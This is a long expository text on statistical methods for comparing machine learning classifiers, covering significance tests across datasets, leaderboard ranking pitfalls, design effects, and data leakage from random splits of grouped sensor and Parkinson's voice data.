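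Another study compared two identical support vector machines, but gave one of them the correct answers for a small share of the test cases. When that share was 2%, the average result was not significant (p = 0.085), but 20% of the repeats were significant. A result that is not significant can therefore become significant in a repeat.

Any single experiment gives a very uncertain estimate of the chance that a significant result will repeat. For p = 0.05 in 10-fold cross-validation, Berrar's 95% interval for that chance runs from 5% to nearly 100%. Even for p = 0.0028, the interval starts at 42%.

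The estimate also assumes that the first experiment was typical. In one simulation, naive Bayes beat a support vector machine on an average of 15 out of 20 datasets, and a sign test on the wins was significant in 54% of repeats. But in 90 of the 1,000 repeats, naive Bayes won on exactly 18 datasets. A researcher who saw only one of those repeats would estimate a 99% chance of repeating the result. If researchers mostly publish their significant results, the published gains will tend to be the lucky ones, and Berrar's estimates for them will tend to be too high. Real repeats also differ in ways his simulations leave out, such as the choice of datasets.

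### How often one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule that considers both noise and the size of the difference. Researchers train algorithms A and B many times in pairs, using the same split for both members of each pair, and count how often A scores higher. This proportion estimates the probability that A outperforms B in a single run. They then resample the pairs to get a confidence interval and draw one of three conclusions:

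- If the interval's lower end is at or below 50%, noise could explain the result.
- If its upper end is at or below 75%, the difference is too small to be meaningful.
- If the lower end is above 50% and the upper end above 75%, A is better than B.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* sets a threshold of 75% for the probability that one algorithm beats another in a paired run, because that value separated noise well from the typical published improvement on five deep-learning tasks. By the paper's formula, limiting both false positives and missed improvements to 5% takes 29 paired runs. The same formula gives about 180 runs for a threshold of 60% and about 720 for 55%.

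They tested three rules in simulations based on the variation they had measured on the five tasks. In the next table, a "missed improvement" is a case where A truly beats B in at least 75% of runs but the rule did not detect it.

| Rule | False positives (%) | Missed improvements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each algorithm | About 10 | About 75 |
| Compare averages of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum gain | Under 5 | About 90 |
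| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5 | About 30 |

Comparing averages did badly because of the minimum gain it required. Bouthillier and colleagues set this minimum at about two standard deviations of a single score, to match the average published improvement. But they counted an improvement as meaningful if A beat B in 75% of runs, which takes a true advantage of only about 0.95 standard deviations if the two scores vary independently. The minimum therefore excluded many meaningful improvements, and averaging more runs did not lower it. A t-test avoids this problem because its threshold shrinks as the number of runs grows.

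The 75% threshold rejects differences that are clearly too small, but it doesn't require evidence that A's probability of winning is at least 75%. If A wins 33 of 50 runs, the interval is about 53% to 79%, so A counts as better even though it won only 66% of the time.

On a small UCI table, 29 training runs take very little compute, but resampling the pairs ignores that the splits share rows, as the uncorrected t-test does. The probability of winning a split also depends on the size of the test set, since the better method wins more often when a larger test set reduces the noise. If the gain has a standard error of 2.9 points, as in the running example with training noise, a method must be about two points better to win 75% of single splits.

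### The case against significance tests, and the reply

Chris Drummond and Nathalie Japkowicz argued in 2010 that machine learning put too much emphasis on benchmarks and hypothesis tests. Benavoli and colleagues want the field to abandon significance tests, and point out that the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* has banned them.

Benavoli and colleagues' main objection is that a p-value doesn't give the probability researchers want, that A is better than B, because it is calculated by assuming the two are equal. They add that two different algorithms practically never have exactly the same accuracy, so the null hypothesis is false before the experiment begins, and a test with enough data will reject it however small the difference.

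They also object that whether a result is significant can depend on which comparisons the researcher planned. Suppose a study includes five classifiers and one comparison has a p-value of 0.01. If the researcher planned to compare one classifier with the other four, a standard adjustment for multiple tests (the Bonferroni correction) lowers the threshold to 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the result is significant. If the researcher planned to compare all ten pairs, the threshold is 0.005 and the same result is not significant.

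The objection that any difference becomes significant with enough data has less force for small datasets. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate it with the comparison in which AODE led by 0.21 points. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 cross-validation differences and 0.048 with all 100. But the extra differences came from new splits of the same rows, not from more data. On a dataset with a few hundred rows, tests are much more likely to miss a gain that matters than to flag a trivial one.

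Neumann, Plastino and colleagues (2020), in *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, recommend reporting power and effect size, a measure of how large the difference is, alongside significance tests. They surveyed the 69 articles that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2017. Seventeen used a classification method, and nine of those used a significance test. None of the nine reported power or effect size.

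One example compares two versions of the nearest-neighbor method, one that predicts from the single closest training case and one that uses the closest three. Over ten folds, the three-neighbor version was 2.1 points more accurate on average. An ordinary paired t-test on these scores gives a p-value of 0.052, just short of significance. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size that divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the differences, is 0.71, which counts as a medium effect.

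Cohen's d is a poor substitute for a margin. The standard deviation across folds falls as the folds get larger, so the same 2.1-point gain would have a larger d on a bigger dataset. Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which accounts for the overlap between training sets, raises the p-value in this example to about 0.16.

Berrar has moved closer to this middle position. He and a co-author asked in a 2019 paper whether machine learning should abandon significance testing, but in 2024 he called that unrealistic because the tests are so widely used. He now recommends requiring much smaller p-values for claims of new discoveries, along with an estimate of the chance of repeating the result. Bouthillier and colleagues also require significance, and they add a second requirement for size.

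The strongest reason to keep significance tests is that a valid test stops researchers from announcing gains that chance could easily produce, such as the lead of three cases in the running example. A gain that passes the test may still be too small to matter or may not appear again.

The filter rejects most gains of one or two points on a small dataset. The confidence interval is more useful there because it also gives the range of gains consistent with the data. In the earlier 10x10 cross-validation example, the new method could be anywhere from two points worse than the old one to five points better.

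## Comparing methods over many datasets

One small dataset is rarely enough to tell whether a small gain is real, but most papers report results on ten or twenty. They then claim that the new method is better in general, including on datasets nobody has tried yet.

### The dataset as the unit of evidence

Janez Demšar's 2006 paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* set out what became the standard way to test whether one method beats another across datasets. Demšar treats each dataset as one observation. Researchers can split a dataset as often as they like to get a steady score for each method, but they enter only one score difference per dataset in the test. The sample size is therefore the number of datasets, which Demšar found was usually well below 30.

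Testing over many datasets removes the problem of overlapping splits because the variance comes from differences between datasets. If the datasets are independent, the test has the correct false positive rate even though the splits within each dataset share rows.

Pooling all the test cases instead would make the largest dataset dominate the result. The smartphone activity data would contribute 10,299 rows and Iris only 150.

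Averaging each method's accuracy over the datasets gives every dataset equal weight but creates other problems. A one-point gain removes a much larger share of the errors on an easy dataset than on a hard one, so it is doubtful that the average is meaningful. One unusual dataset can also determine which method has the higher average. A method that gains one point on nine datasets and loses 12 points on the tenth loses 0.3 points on average. Demšar accepts averaging for closely related problems, such as data on the same disease from several hospitals. The four heart disease databases in the UCI repository would qualify.

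A paired t-test on the differences has the same weaknesses. If a method gains one point on nine datasets and 12 points on the tenth, the mean gain is 2.1 points. The large win also raises the standard deviation to 3.5 points, so t is only 1.9 and the p-value is 0.09. The gain is not significant at the 0.05 level, even though the method won on every dataset.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods

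Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with datasets in place of splits. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the two methods on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets where the new method won, and separately those where it lost. Split the ranks of any zero differences evenly between the two sums.
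4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value. With 14 datasets, a sum of 21 or less is significant at the 5% level.

In the example with the nine small gains and one large one, this test gives a p-value of 0.002, because all ten differences favor the new method.

Demšar illustrated the procedure with C4.5 on 14 UCI datasets. One version used a fixed minimum number of cases per leaf (the end point of a branch), and the other tuned it. The tuned version had a higher AUROC on ten datasets, a lower one on two, and tied on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12, so the difference was significant. Most of the differences were small, with a median of 0.008.

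The sign test only counts wins. It doesn't assume that differences on different datasets are comparable, but it is much weaker. With 14 datasets, a method needs 11 wins to reach significance in Demšar's table.

### How small gains add up

The next example uses invented accuracy differences on 14 datasets of a few hundred rows each. The new method's gains, in points, are +3.1, +2.8, +2.4, +2.0, +1.7, +1.5, +1.2, +1.0, +0.9, +0.6, +0.3, −0.2, −0.7 and −1.4, an average of 1.1.

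In the earlier example of 10x10 cross-validation, a gain had to reach 3.5 points to be significant in the corrected t-test. If that threshold applies to all 14 datasets, no single gain is significant. But the three losses have ranks 1, 4 and 8, which add up to 13, so the Wilcoxon test across datasets gives a p-value of 0.011.

The two results are compatible. Each dataset alone is too small to show a gain of this size, but 11 wins, including all the largest differences, would be unusual if the methods were equally good. Demšar imagined an algorithm that beat another on all of 1,000 datasets without ever winning significantly, which nobody would attribute to luck. He therefore advised against the common practice of counting only significant wins, because it discards most of this evidence.

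The significant result means that the new method tends to do better on datasets like these 14. It doesn't establish which of the 11 wins are real, and a hospital with its own data could still find the old method better. A significant gain can also be small. The average here is 1.1 points, close to the one-point margin below which some researchers treat methods as practically equivalent.

The number of datasets needed can be calculated in the same way as the number of test cases. Let b be the standard deviation of the true gain from one dataset to another, w the standard error of the measured gain within each dataset, and d the average true gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of datasets is roughly

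N ≈ 7.85 × (b² + w²) / d².

With a true gain of one point on every dataset and a within-dataset standard error of 1.74 points, as in the 10x10 example, the formula gives 24 datasets. If the true gain varies across datasets with a standard deviation of two points, the formula gives 55. It assumes normally distributed gains, and the Wilcoxon test needs slightly more datasets. On one dataset with that standard error, the chance of detecting a one-point gain is about 9%.

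### The Friedman test and the critical difference

When a study compares several methods, testing every pair at the 5% level produces too many false positives. Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks over the datasets. If all k methods were equally good, every average rank would be close to (k + 1)/2.

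His example adds two more versions of C4.5 to the earlier pair. One tunes a confidence setting, and the other tunes both that setting and the leaf size.

| Version of C4.5 | Average rank on 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| Both settings tuned | 1.964 |
| Leaf size tuned | 2.000 |
| Confidence setting tuned | 2.893 |
| Neither tuned | 3.143 |

With R for the average ranks and N for the number of datasets, the Friedman statistic is

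χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4).

The Friedman statistic χ² is 9.28 here. Demšar prefers a less conservative statistic, (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²), where N is the number of datasets and k the number of classifiers compared. It gives 3.69, which is above the critical value of 2.85, so we can reject the hypothesis that the four classifiers perform equally well.

To find out which ones differ, researchers usually calculate a critical difference, the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant:

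critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

The value of q depends on the number of methods and corrects for testing every pair. For four methods it is 2.569, so the critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/84), or 1.25 ranks. The largest gap in the table, between tuning both settings and tuning neither, is 1.18 ranks. The Friedman test detected a difference among the methods, but the follow-up Nemenyi test is not powerful enough to identify which methods differ.

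The critical difference grows quickly with the number of methods. With ten methods on 14 datasets, the average ranks of two methods would have to differ by 3.6. Adding datasets reduces the critical difference slowly, and with four methods on 50 datasets it would still be 0.66.

A researcher who plans only to compare new methods with one baseline makes fewer comparisons and can use a less demanding test. The Bonferroni-Dunn test uses a smaller q. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first that is too large. On Demšar's data, the choice of test changes the conclusion:

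| Test | Leaf size tuned vs. neither | Both tuned vs. neither |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi, all six pairs | Not significant | Not significant |
| Bonferroni-Dunn, three comparisons with the baseline | Not significant | Significant |
| Holm, three comparisons with the baseline | Significant | Significant |
| Wilcoxon on the pair alone, uncorrected | Significant | Significant |

The researcher therefore has to choose the test and the comparisons before seeing the results.

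### Ranks that depend on the other methods

A method's rank depends on every other method in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) showed in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* that the result of a mean-rank test between two methods can change when only the other methods change.

Suppose two studies each compare four methods on 14 datasets, and in both, method A beats method B on 10 datasets and loses on the other four. In the first study, the other two methods are weak baselines that always take the last two places. In the second, they are slightly worse variants of A that always finish just behind it, so B finishes fourth whenever A wins.

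| Other two methods | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | Gap | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | 1.29 | 1.71 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| Weaker variants of A | 1.29 | 3.14 | 1.86 | 1.25 |

A's scores are the same in both studies, and so are B's, but the difference between A and B is significant only in the second. Researchers often add a few variants of a new method to the table, which can create this effect by accident. A sign test on A and B alone gives a p-value of 0.18 in both studies.

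Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend that, after the Friedman test, each pair of methods be compared with a test that uses only those two methods' results, such as the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, with a correction for the number of pairs. *Beyond IID*, which introduced the BeyondArena benchmark in June 2026, follows this advice, using Wilcoxon tests and a Holm correction.

Leaderboards have a similar problem. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. Its main ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess based on how often each model beats the others. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) added imaginary models to TabArena's results for 27 real ones. An imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset ranked first on Elo and on average rank, because no real model was that consistent. Another that came first on more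 than half of the datasets and last on the rest missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures.

Such a leaderboard is useful for choosing a safe default, but a model can rank first on average without being the best on any dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues propose also testing the models within each dataset and counting how often one significantly beats all the others. Nine of the 27 models did so on at least one dataset, but RealMLP, a neural network that ranked first when TabArena came out, was not among them. These counts are probably too high, because the researchers ran Wilcoxon tests on repeated cross-validation folds as if the folds were independent.

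### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

In the best-known comparison on UCI data, *Do We Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014), Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, nearly all from UCI. To put the datasets on a common scale, they divided each classifier's accuracy on a dataset by the highest accuracy any classifier reached on it. The best random forest averaged 94.1% of the maximum, and the best support vector machine 92.3%. They concluded that random forests were clearly the best family.

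Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) disputed this in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* They objected that the original researchers had chosen each classifier's settings on one split of the data and then scored it by cross-validation on the whole dataset, so rows used for tuning also counted as test cases. They also objected that the researchers had left out runs that ended in errors, which biased the comparison. The original study's own significance tests did not show that random forests were more accurate than support vector machines or neural networks.

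Even 121 datasets could not separate the leading families, which were also close together in Wainer's comparison on most of the same datasets.

Newer methods have since overtaken random forests. *Beyond IID* scores each method on each dataset from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. With tuning and several models combined, random forests averaged 0.38 over 142 datasets, compared with 0.17 for CatBoost, a gradient boosting method, and 0.12 for RealMLP.

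### How many datasets a ranking needs

Demšar's tests treat the datasets as independent draws from the population of problems that the claim covers. In practice, researchers choose from the datasets that are public, and their choice can affect the result.

In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,030 datasets and ranked eight models on random subsets of them, with 20 subsets of each size. With fewer than about 50 datasets, the ranks swung widely, and some neural networks and boosted trees occasionally came first. On larger subsets the ranking stabilized, with TabPFN first. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, and it can make predictions for a new table without further training.

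Most papers that introduce a new method use far fewer than 50 datasets. But the threshold comes from models with default settings and one fixed 80/20 split per dataset, and comparing methods that differ more would take fewer datasets. The selection rules also matter. Jiang and colleagues kept a dataset only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) or, for numerical targets, on R². That removes tables on which all four do very well, as is common with easy UCI sets. All four models were also among the eight in the comparison.

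*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text, estimates how closely two independent benchmarks would agree in ranking methods. It assumes that its tables are a sample from a larger population and measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of method pairs that two rankings put in a different order. The estimate comes from repeatedly drawing two separate sets of up to 54 tables each, comparing the resulting rankings, and using a theoretical curve to extend the result to 108 tables.

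| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in a different order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks of 54 tables | 0.86 | 7 |
| Two benchmarks of 108 tables | 0.90 | 5 |
| One benchmark of 108 tables and the whole population | 0.93 | 3.5 |

Two benchmarks differ from each other more than either differs from the truth, because each has its own errors. If each puts a given pair of methods in the wrong order with probability p, they disagree about that pair with probability 2p(1 − p). This is almost 2p when p is small, but less for closely matched methods, because the benchmarks are then often both wrong about the same pair. For a benchmark of this size, the overall ratio of disagreement between benchmarks to disagreement with the truth is estimated to be about 1.41.

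The 3.5% error rate covers all pairs of methods, including pairs that are far apart. Mistakes will be most common among closely matched methods, which are usually the ones competing for first place.

The estimate also holds only for the population that the tables represent, so adding more datasets of one kind cannot show how a method will do on another. STRABLE ranked the methods separately on the third of its tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, and the two rankings barely agreed, with a tau of 0.09.

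### More splits or more datasets

Repeated splits can reduce the uncertainty of a general claim only to a limited extent. The standard error of the average gain over N datasets is √((b² + w²)/N). Extra splits reduce only w, the uncertainty within each dataset, and cannot reduce it below a certain level.

Suppose true gains vary between datasets with a standard deviation of two points, and each dataset resembles the running example, where the paired standard error is 2.5 points after one split and about 1.1 after very many splits.

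| Datasets | Splits per dataset | Standard error of the average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 51 | Very many | 0.32 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 204 | 1 | 0.22 |

Doubling the number of datasets helps about as much as unlimited splits, and once splits are unlimited, only more datasets can help. In *TABRELIBENCH*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark because TabArena's 51 datasets were too few for their analysis, and extra splits could not fix that.

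For the same reason, one split per dataset was enough for the overall ranking in *Beyond IID* but not for results on individual datasets. For those, the number of splits in that paper depends on how well the rankings from different splits agree. If the average correlation between splits is ρ, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 4(1 − ρ)/ρ splits, which is four when ρ is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.2.

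Wilcoxon tests on BeyondArena show how the number and size of the datasets affect what researchers can conclude. The benchmark has 27 versions of 11 methods, which makes 351 pairs. The next table shows how many pairs differed significantly after the Holm correction. (In the grouped datasets, all rows from one source stay on the same side of the split.)

| Datasets included | Number of datasets | Pairs that differ significantly (%) |
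|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 74 |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | 46 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 training rows | 38 | 61 |
| Grouped | 18 | 5 |
| With text features | 16 | 24 |

The 52 smallest datasets separated fewer pairs of methods than 38 larger ones. Noisier scores on small datasets are a likely reason, although the methods may also perform more similarly there. The grouped datasets separated only 18 of the 351 pairs, so the ranking of methods on them supports few claims about particular methods.

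### What the average leaves out

Demšar's procedure ignores the uncertainty within each dataset, so a gain of 0.5 points on 150 examples gets the same rank as a gain of 0.5 points on 50,000. This doesn't normally cause false positives, because the noise is already part of the variation between datasets, but it wastes information about which results are more reliable. Demšar knew of no test that could include results from several overlapping splits. The more detailed Bayesian model of Benavoli and colleagues accounts for the uncertainty within each dataset.

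Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes simpler checks that researchers can run on results they already have. They apply to the method with the better average:

- Its average gain should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gains across datasets.
- It should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Reversing the order of the averages should require removing more than 20% of the datasets.

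The invented example with 14 datasets passes all three checks. The new method's average gain is 0.8 standard deviations, it wins on 79% of the datasets, and eight datasets would have to be removed before the old method came out ahead. In the earlier case of nine one-point gains and a 12-point loss, the old method has the better average but wins on only one dataset in ten, and its lead disappears when that dataset is removed.

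Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards in several fields of AI, using up to 20 of the best models on each. In more than half of the comparisons, the better model failed at least one check. On a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models. Using seven subjects or all 57 made little difference. This is plausible, since adding tasks makes an average more precise but doesn't make the gains more consistent. A model that fails a check may still be better on average, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

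### The gaps between today's leading methods

The gaps between leading methods are currently small. Zhao and colleagues compared 11 tabular foundation models with five conventional configurations on 160 classification datasets. They used at most 10,000 rows from each dataset and averaged results over five random 50/50 splits. The next table shows the four models with the best average ranks for accuracy, followed by two conventional methods.

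| Method | Median accuracy (%) | Average rank among 16 | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 90.5 | 4.66 | 4.07 to 5.28 |
| TabFM | 90.1 | 4.77 | 4.23 to 5.32 |
| TabPFNv3.5 | 90.2 | 4.91 | 4.47 to 5.38 |
| Causilo | 90.1 | 5.46 | 5.04 to 5.88 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 88.3 | 11.32 | 10.81 to 11.83 |
| RealMLP, default settings | 89.3 | 13.88 | 13.43 to 14.28 |

The medians of the four leaders are within 0.4 points of one another. With 16 methods and 160 datasets, the critical difference is about 1.8 ranks, and the four leaders' average ranks are within 0.8 of one another, so even this many datasets cannot establish which is the most accurate. On TabArena's leaderboard in October 2026, the top models were largely the same, but several had changed order.

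Accuracies combined across datasets can also mislead when comparing RealMLP with tuned XGBoost. RealMLP's median accuracy is a point higher, but its average rank is two and a half places worse.

Tuned XGBoost is 2.2 points behind LimiX-2 in median accuracy and well behind in rank, so the difference is statistically clear. But the comparison somewhat favors the foundation models, which used all the training rows, while XGBoost and RealMLP were trained on only four fifths of them, with the rest held out for validation. Retraining these two methods on all the rows would probably close part of the gap.

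## Sensor and patient data in which records are not independent

The earlier formulas for a single dataset use the number of rows as the sample size, which assumes that each row is a separate draw from the population. The Pima data fit this assumption because every row describes a different woman. In many sensor and patient datasets, however, one person, device or session contributes dozens or hundreds of rows, which makes the usual standard error too small. Measured accuracy can also be too high, because a random split puts rows from the same person in both the training and test data, and a model can score well by recognizing the person.

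### Two UCI datasets with repeated records

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the smartphone activity data came from 30 volunteers carrying a phone that measured motion 50 times a second. The readings are divided into windows of 128, and each window shares 64 readings with the next. The official test set has 2,947 windows from nine volunteers who are not in the training set.

Researchers who merge the training and test sets and reshuffle the rows lose this protection. In a random 80/20 split, both neighbors of a test window land in the training set 64% of the time, in which case the training data contain every reading in that window.

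The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008) has 195 voice recordings, about six per person. Its page lists 31 people, 23 with Parkinson's disease, but the correct number of people is probably 32. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) counts 32 people, 24 with the disease. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) gives the same counts, based on the recording names in the file. According to *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson’s Disease Screening* (2026), 147 of the recordings come from people with the disease, so a rule that always predicts Parkinson's is right 75.4% of the time.

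### How much information the test set holds

Suppose that each person contributes m test rows and that the model labels a fraction p of all rows correctly. Let r be the correlation between the results (right or wrong) on two rows from the same person. The variance of one person's number of correct answers contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

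With independent rows, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The extra factor is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies this formula, which Kish published in 1965 for surveys, to classifier scores. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect, and the corrected standard error is the binomial standard error multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

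The official smartphone test set has 2,947 windows from 9 people, so m is about 327. If r is 0.05, the design effect is 17.3, and the 2,947 windows give about as much information as 170 independent ones. At 96% accuracy, the standard error is then 1.5 points, instead of the 0.4 points it would be if all the windows were independent.

| Assumed r | Design effect | Effective number of windows | Standard error at 96% (points) |
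|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,947 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.3 | 691 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 17.3 | 170 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 66.3 | 44 | 2.9 |

An r of 0.05 means the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across people is about 4.4 points. Results on the same data suggest this is realistic. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) tested eight models on five folds of about six volunteers each. The standard deviation across folds averaged 2.9 points, which implies an r of about 0.08 if differences between people caused all of that variation. This estimate is rough because it uses only five folds and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each activity, instead of accuracy.

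Recording the same nine people for longer would barely help. With r at 0.05, the effective size can never exceed 9/0.05, or 180 windows.

A dataset's effective size also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows carried as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the gains on two rows from the same person. It is small if the new method helps everyone about equally and large if it helps a few people a lot.

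### Overlapping windows in training and test data

Hammerla and Plötz (2015), in *Let's (not) stick together*, pointed out that neighboring windows in a motion recording are not independent, so random cross-validation suits such data poorly. They designed a version of cross-validation to avoid the resulting bias and tested it on two datasets. Scores dropped significantly with a variety of features and classifiers, and they dropped most for long, repetitive activities.

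The bias grows with the overlap. When windows of length L start s readings apart, each shares (L − s)/L of its readings with the next. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compared random-split runs that differed only in s. Raising s from 2 to 20 lowered macro precision (the average precision across classes) by a median of 4.2 points, and raising s from 2 to 100 lowered it by 25.6 points. Larger steps also produce fewer training windows, which may explain part of the drop.

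Overlapping windows also inflate the scores of some algorithms more than others. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that held out one person at a time, using motion data from 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. With separate windows, the F1 scores of nearest neighbor and decision trees were about 10% higher in ordinary cross-validation, while naive Bayes and a nearest-centroid classifier scored about the same either way. With overlapping windows, the gap for nearest neighbor and decision trees rose to about 16%. These two methods can memorize individual rows, so they benefit most when the training data contain near-copies of the test rows. A random split can therefore make one method look better than another when they would do equally well on new people.

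### How a model recognizes people

Even without overlapping windows, recordings of the same person resemble one another. If a voice model is trained on five recordings of a patient, it can label the sixth correctly by matching the voice, without learning anything about the disease.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues measured how much a model gains this way:

1. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that each person's recordings still shared one diagnosis but it was no longer related to the disease.
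2. They split the recordings at random, trained a random forest and measured its AUROC on the test recordings.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times.

If the model could not recognize people, its scores with shuffled diagnoses would center on 0.5. With voice recordings from 22 people in a smartphone study called mPower, they centered on 0.95. The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the model had learned who was speaking but little or nothing about Parkinson's. On finger-tapping data from the same study, the score with the true diagnoses was clearly higher than most of the shuffled ones, so that model had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled scores on the mPower data fell as the number of people grew, because more people are harder to tell apart. On the UCI voice data, the shuffled scores were also well above 0.5.

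Some researchers defend random splits of recordings, arguing that patients differ so much that a model trained on only some of them will underfit, so holding out whole people makes the error look too high. Chaibub Neto and colleagues agree that such models can underfit, but they say that the remedy is to include more people and that underfitting alone cannot explain their results. The shuffled diagnoses support them, since a model can predict a meaningless diagnosis only by identifying the person.

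Random splits were common in this field. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements split their data by record. *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (2017) reports published accuracies from 91.4% to 100% on the UCI voice data and describes the high ones as suspect. In the 2025 review *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, only eight studies used leave-one-out methods, while 28 used k-fold cross-validation and 25 used a fixed split. Some of the eight left out one recording at a time, which does not solve the problem because the person's other recordings stay in the training data.

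### How far scores fall with grouped splits

In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) trained the same models on three activity datasets, using both random splits and grouped splits, which keep all rows from one source together. Two of the datasets contain recordings from body-worn sensors. The third, Milan, contains signals from motion and door sensors in one home, which they grouped by date. Pebrianto made the same comparison for one neural network on the UCI smartphone data and on KU-HAR, a similar dataset with 89 people.

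| Data | Grouped by | Score | Random split (%) | Grouped split (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI smartphone activity | 30 people | Macro-F1 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 3 |
| KU-HAR | 89 people | Macro-F1 | 89.4 | 80.1 | 9 |
| PAMAP2 | 9 people | Balanced accuracy | 90.9 | 85.5 | 5 |
| MHEALTH | 10 people | Balanced accuracy | 97.6 | 85.5 | 12 |
| Milan smart home | Date | Balanced accuracy | 92.9 | 60.1 | 33 |

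Every drop is larger than a gain of one or two points. The figures for PAMAP2 and MHEALTH are imprecise because each grouped test set had only two people. On the smartphone data, the 3-point drop is larger than the differences between most of the models. With grouped folds, the best conventional method scored 92.9% and the best neural network 93.6%. Tello and colleagues list 18 activity-recognition studies from 2017 to 2023 that split windows at random, including two that reported F1 scores above 98% on the UCI smartphone data.

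Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared two ways of splitting the Parkinson's voice data, using the same model and number of folds. AUROC was 0.892 with random folds and 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings together. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.09 to 0.33, so random folds did inflate the score, but the size of the inflation is uncertain with so few people.

Another UCI dataset has 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's, and the task is to predict how severe their symptoms are. Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured R², the share of the variation that a model explains, which is zero for a model that always predicts the average. R² fell from 0.105 with random folds to −0.037 with folds grouped by patient. For patients not in the training data, predictions from the voice measurements were therefore no better than always predicting the average severity.

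Grouping does not always matter this much. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of brain recordings made with near-infrared light, trained and tested models on data from the same person. Replacing randomly shuffled trials with consecutive blocks lowered average accuracy from 59.9% to 58.6%, with most of the drop coming from four of the 23 tasks, and hardly changed the ranking of the models. How much a random split can leak depends on how alike the rows within a group are. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) measures this by the correlation within groups. When groups have thousands of rows, even a small correlation can produce a large design effect, though a random split leaks very little.

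### Gas sensors that drift

Rows can also depend on when they were recorded. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) has 13,910 measurements of six gases from 16 chemical sensors. Such sensors drift, responding differently to the same gas over time. The dataset's page gives the recording period as 36 months, but the dates it lists, January 2007 to February 2011, span 50.

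The creators sorted the measurements into ten batches, from months 1 and 2 in the first to month 36 in the last. Ten-fold cross-validation within each of the first nine batches gave accuracies between 98.9% and 100%. These scores show that a classifier can tell the gases apart when its training and test data come from the same period. They give little evidence of how well a classifier trained in month 2 would work in month 36, the harder task that the creators collected the data to study. A random split of all ten batches would hide most of the drift, because nearly every test measurement would have training measurements from the same period. A fair test trains on earlier batches and tests on later ones.

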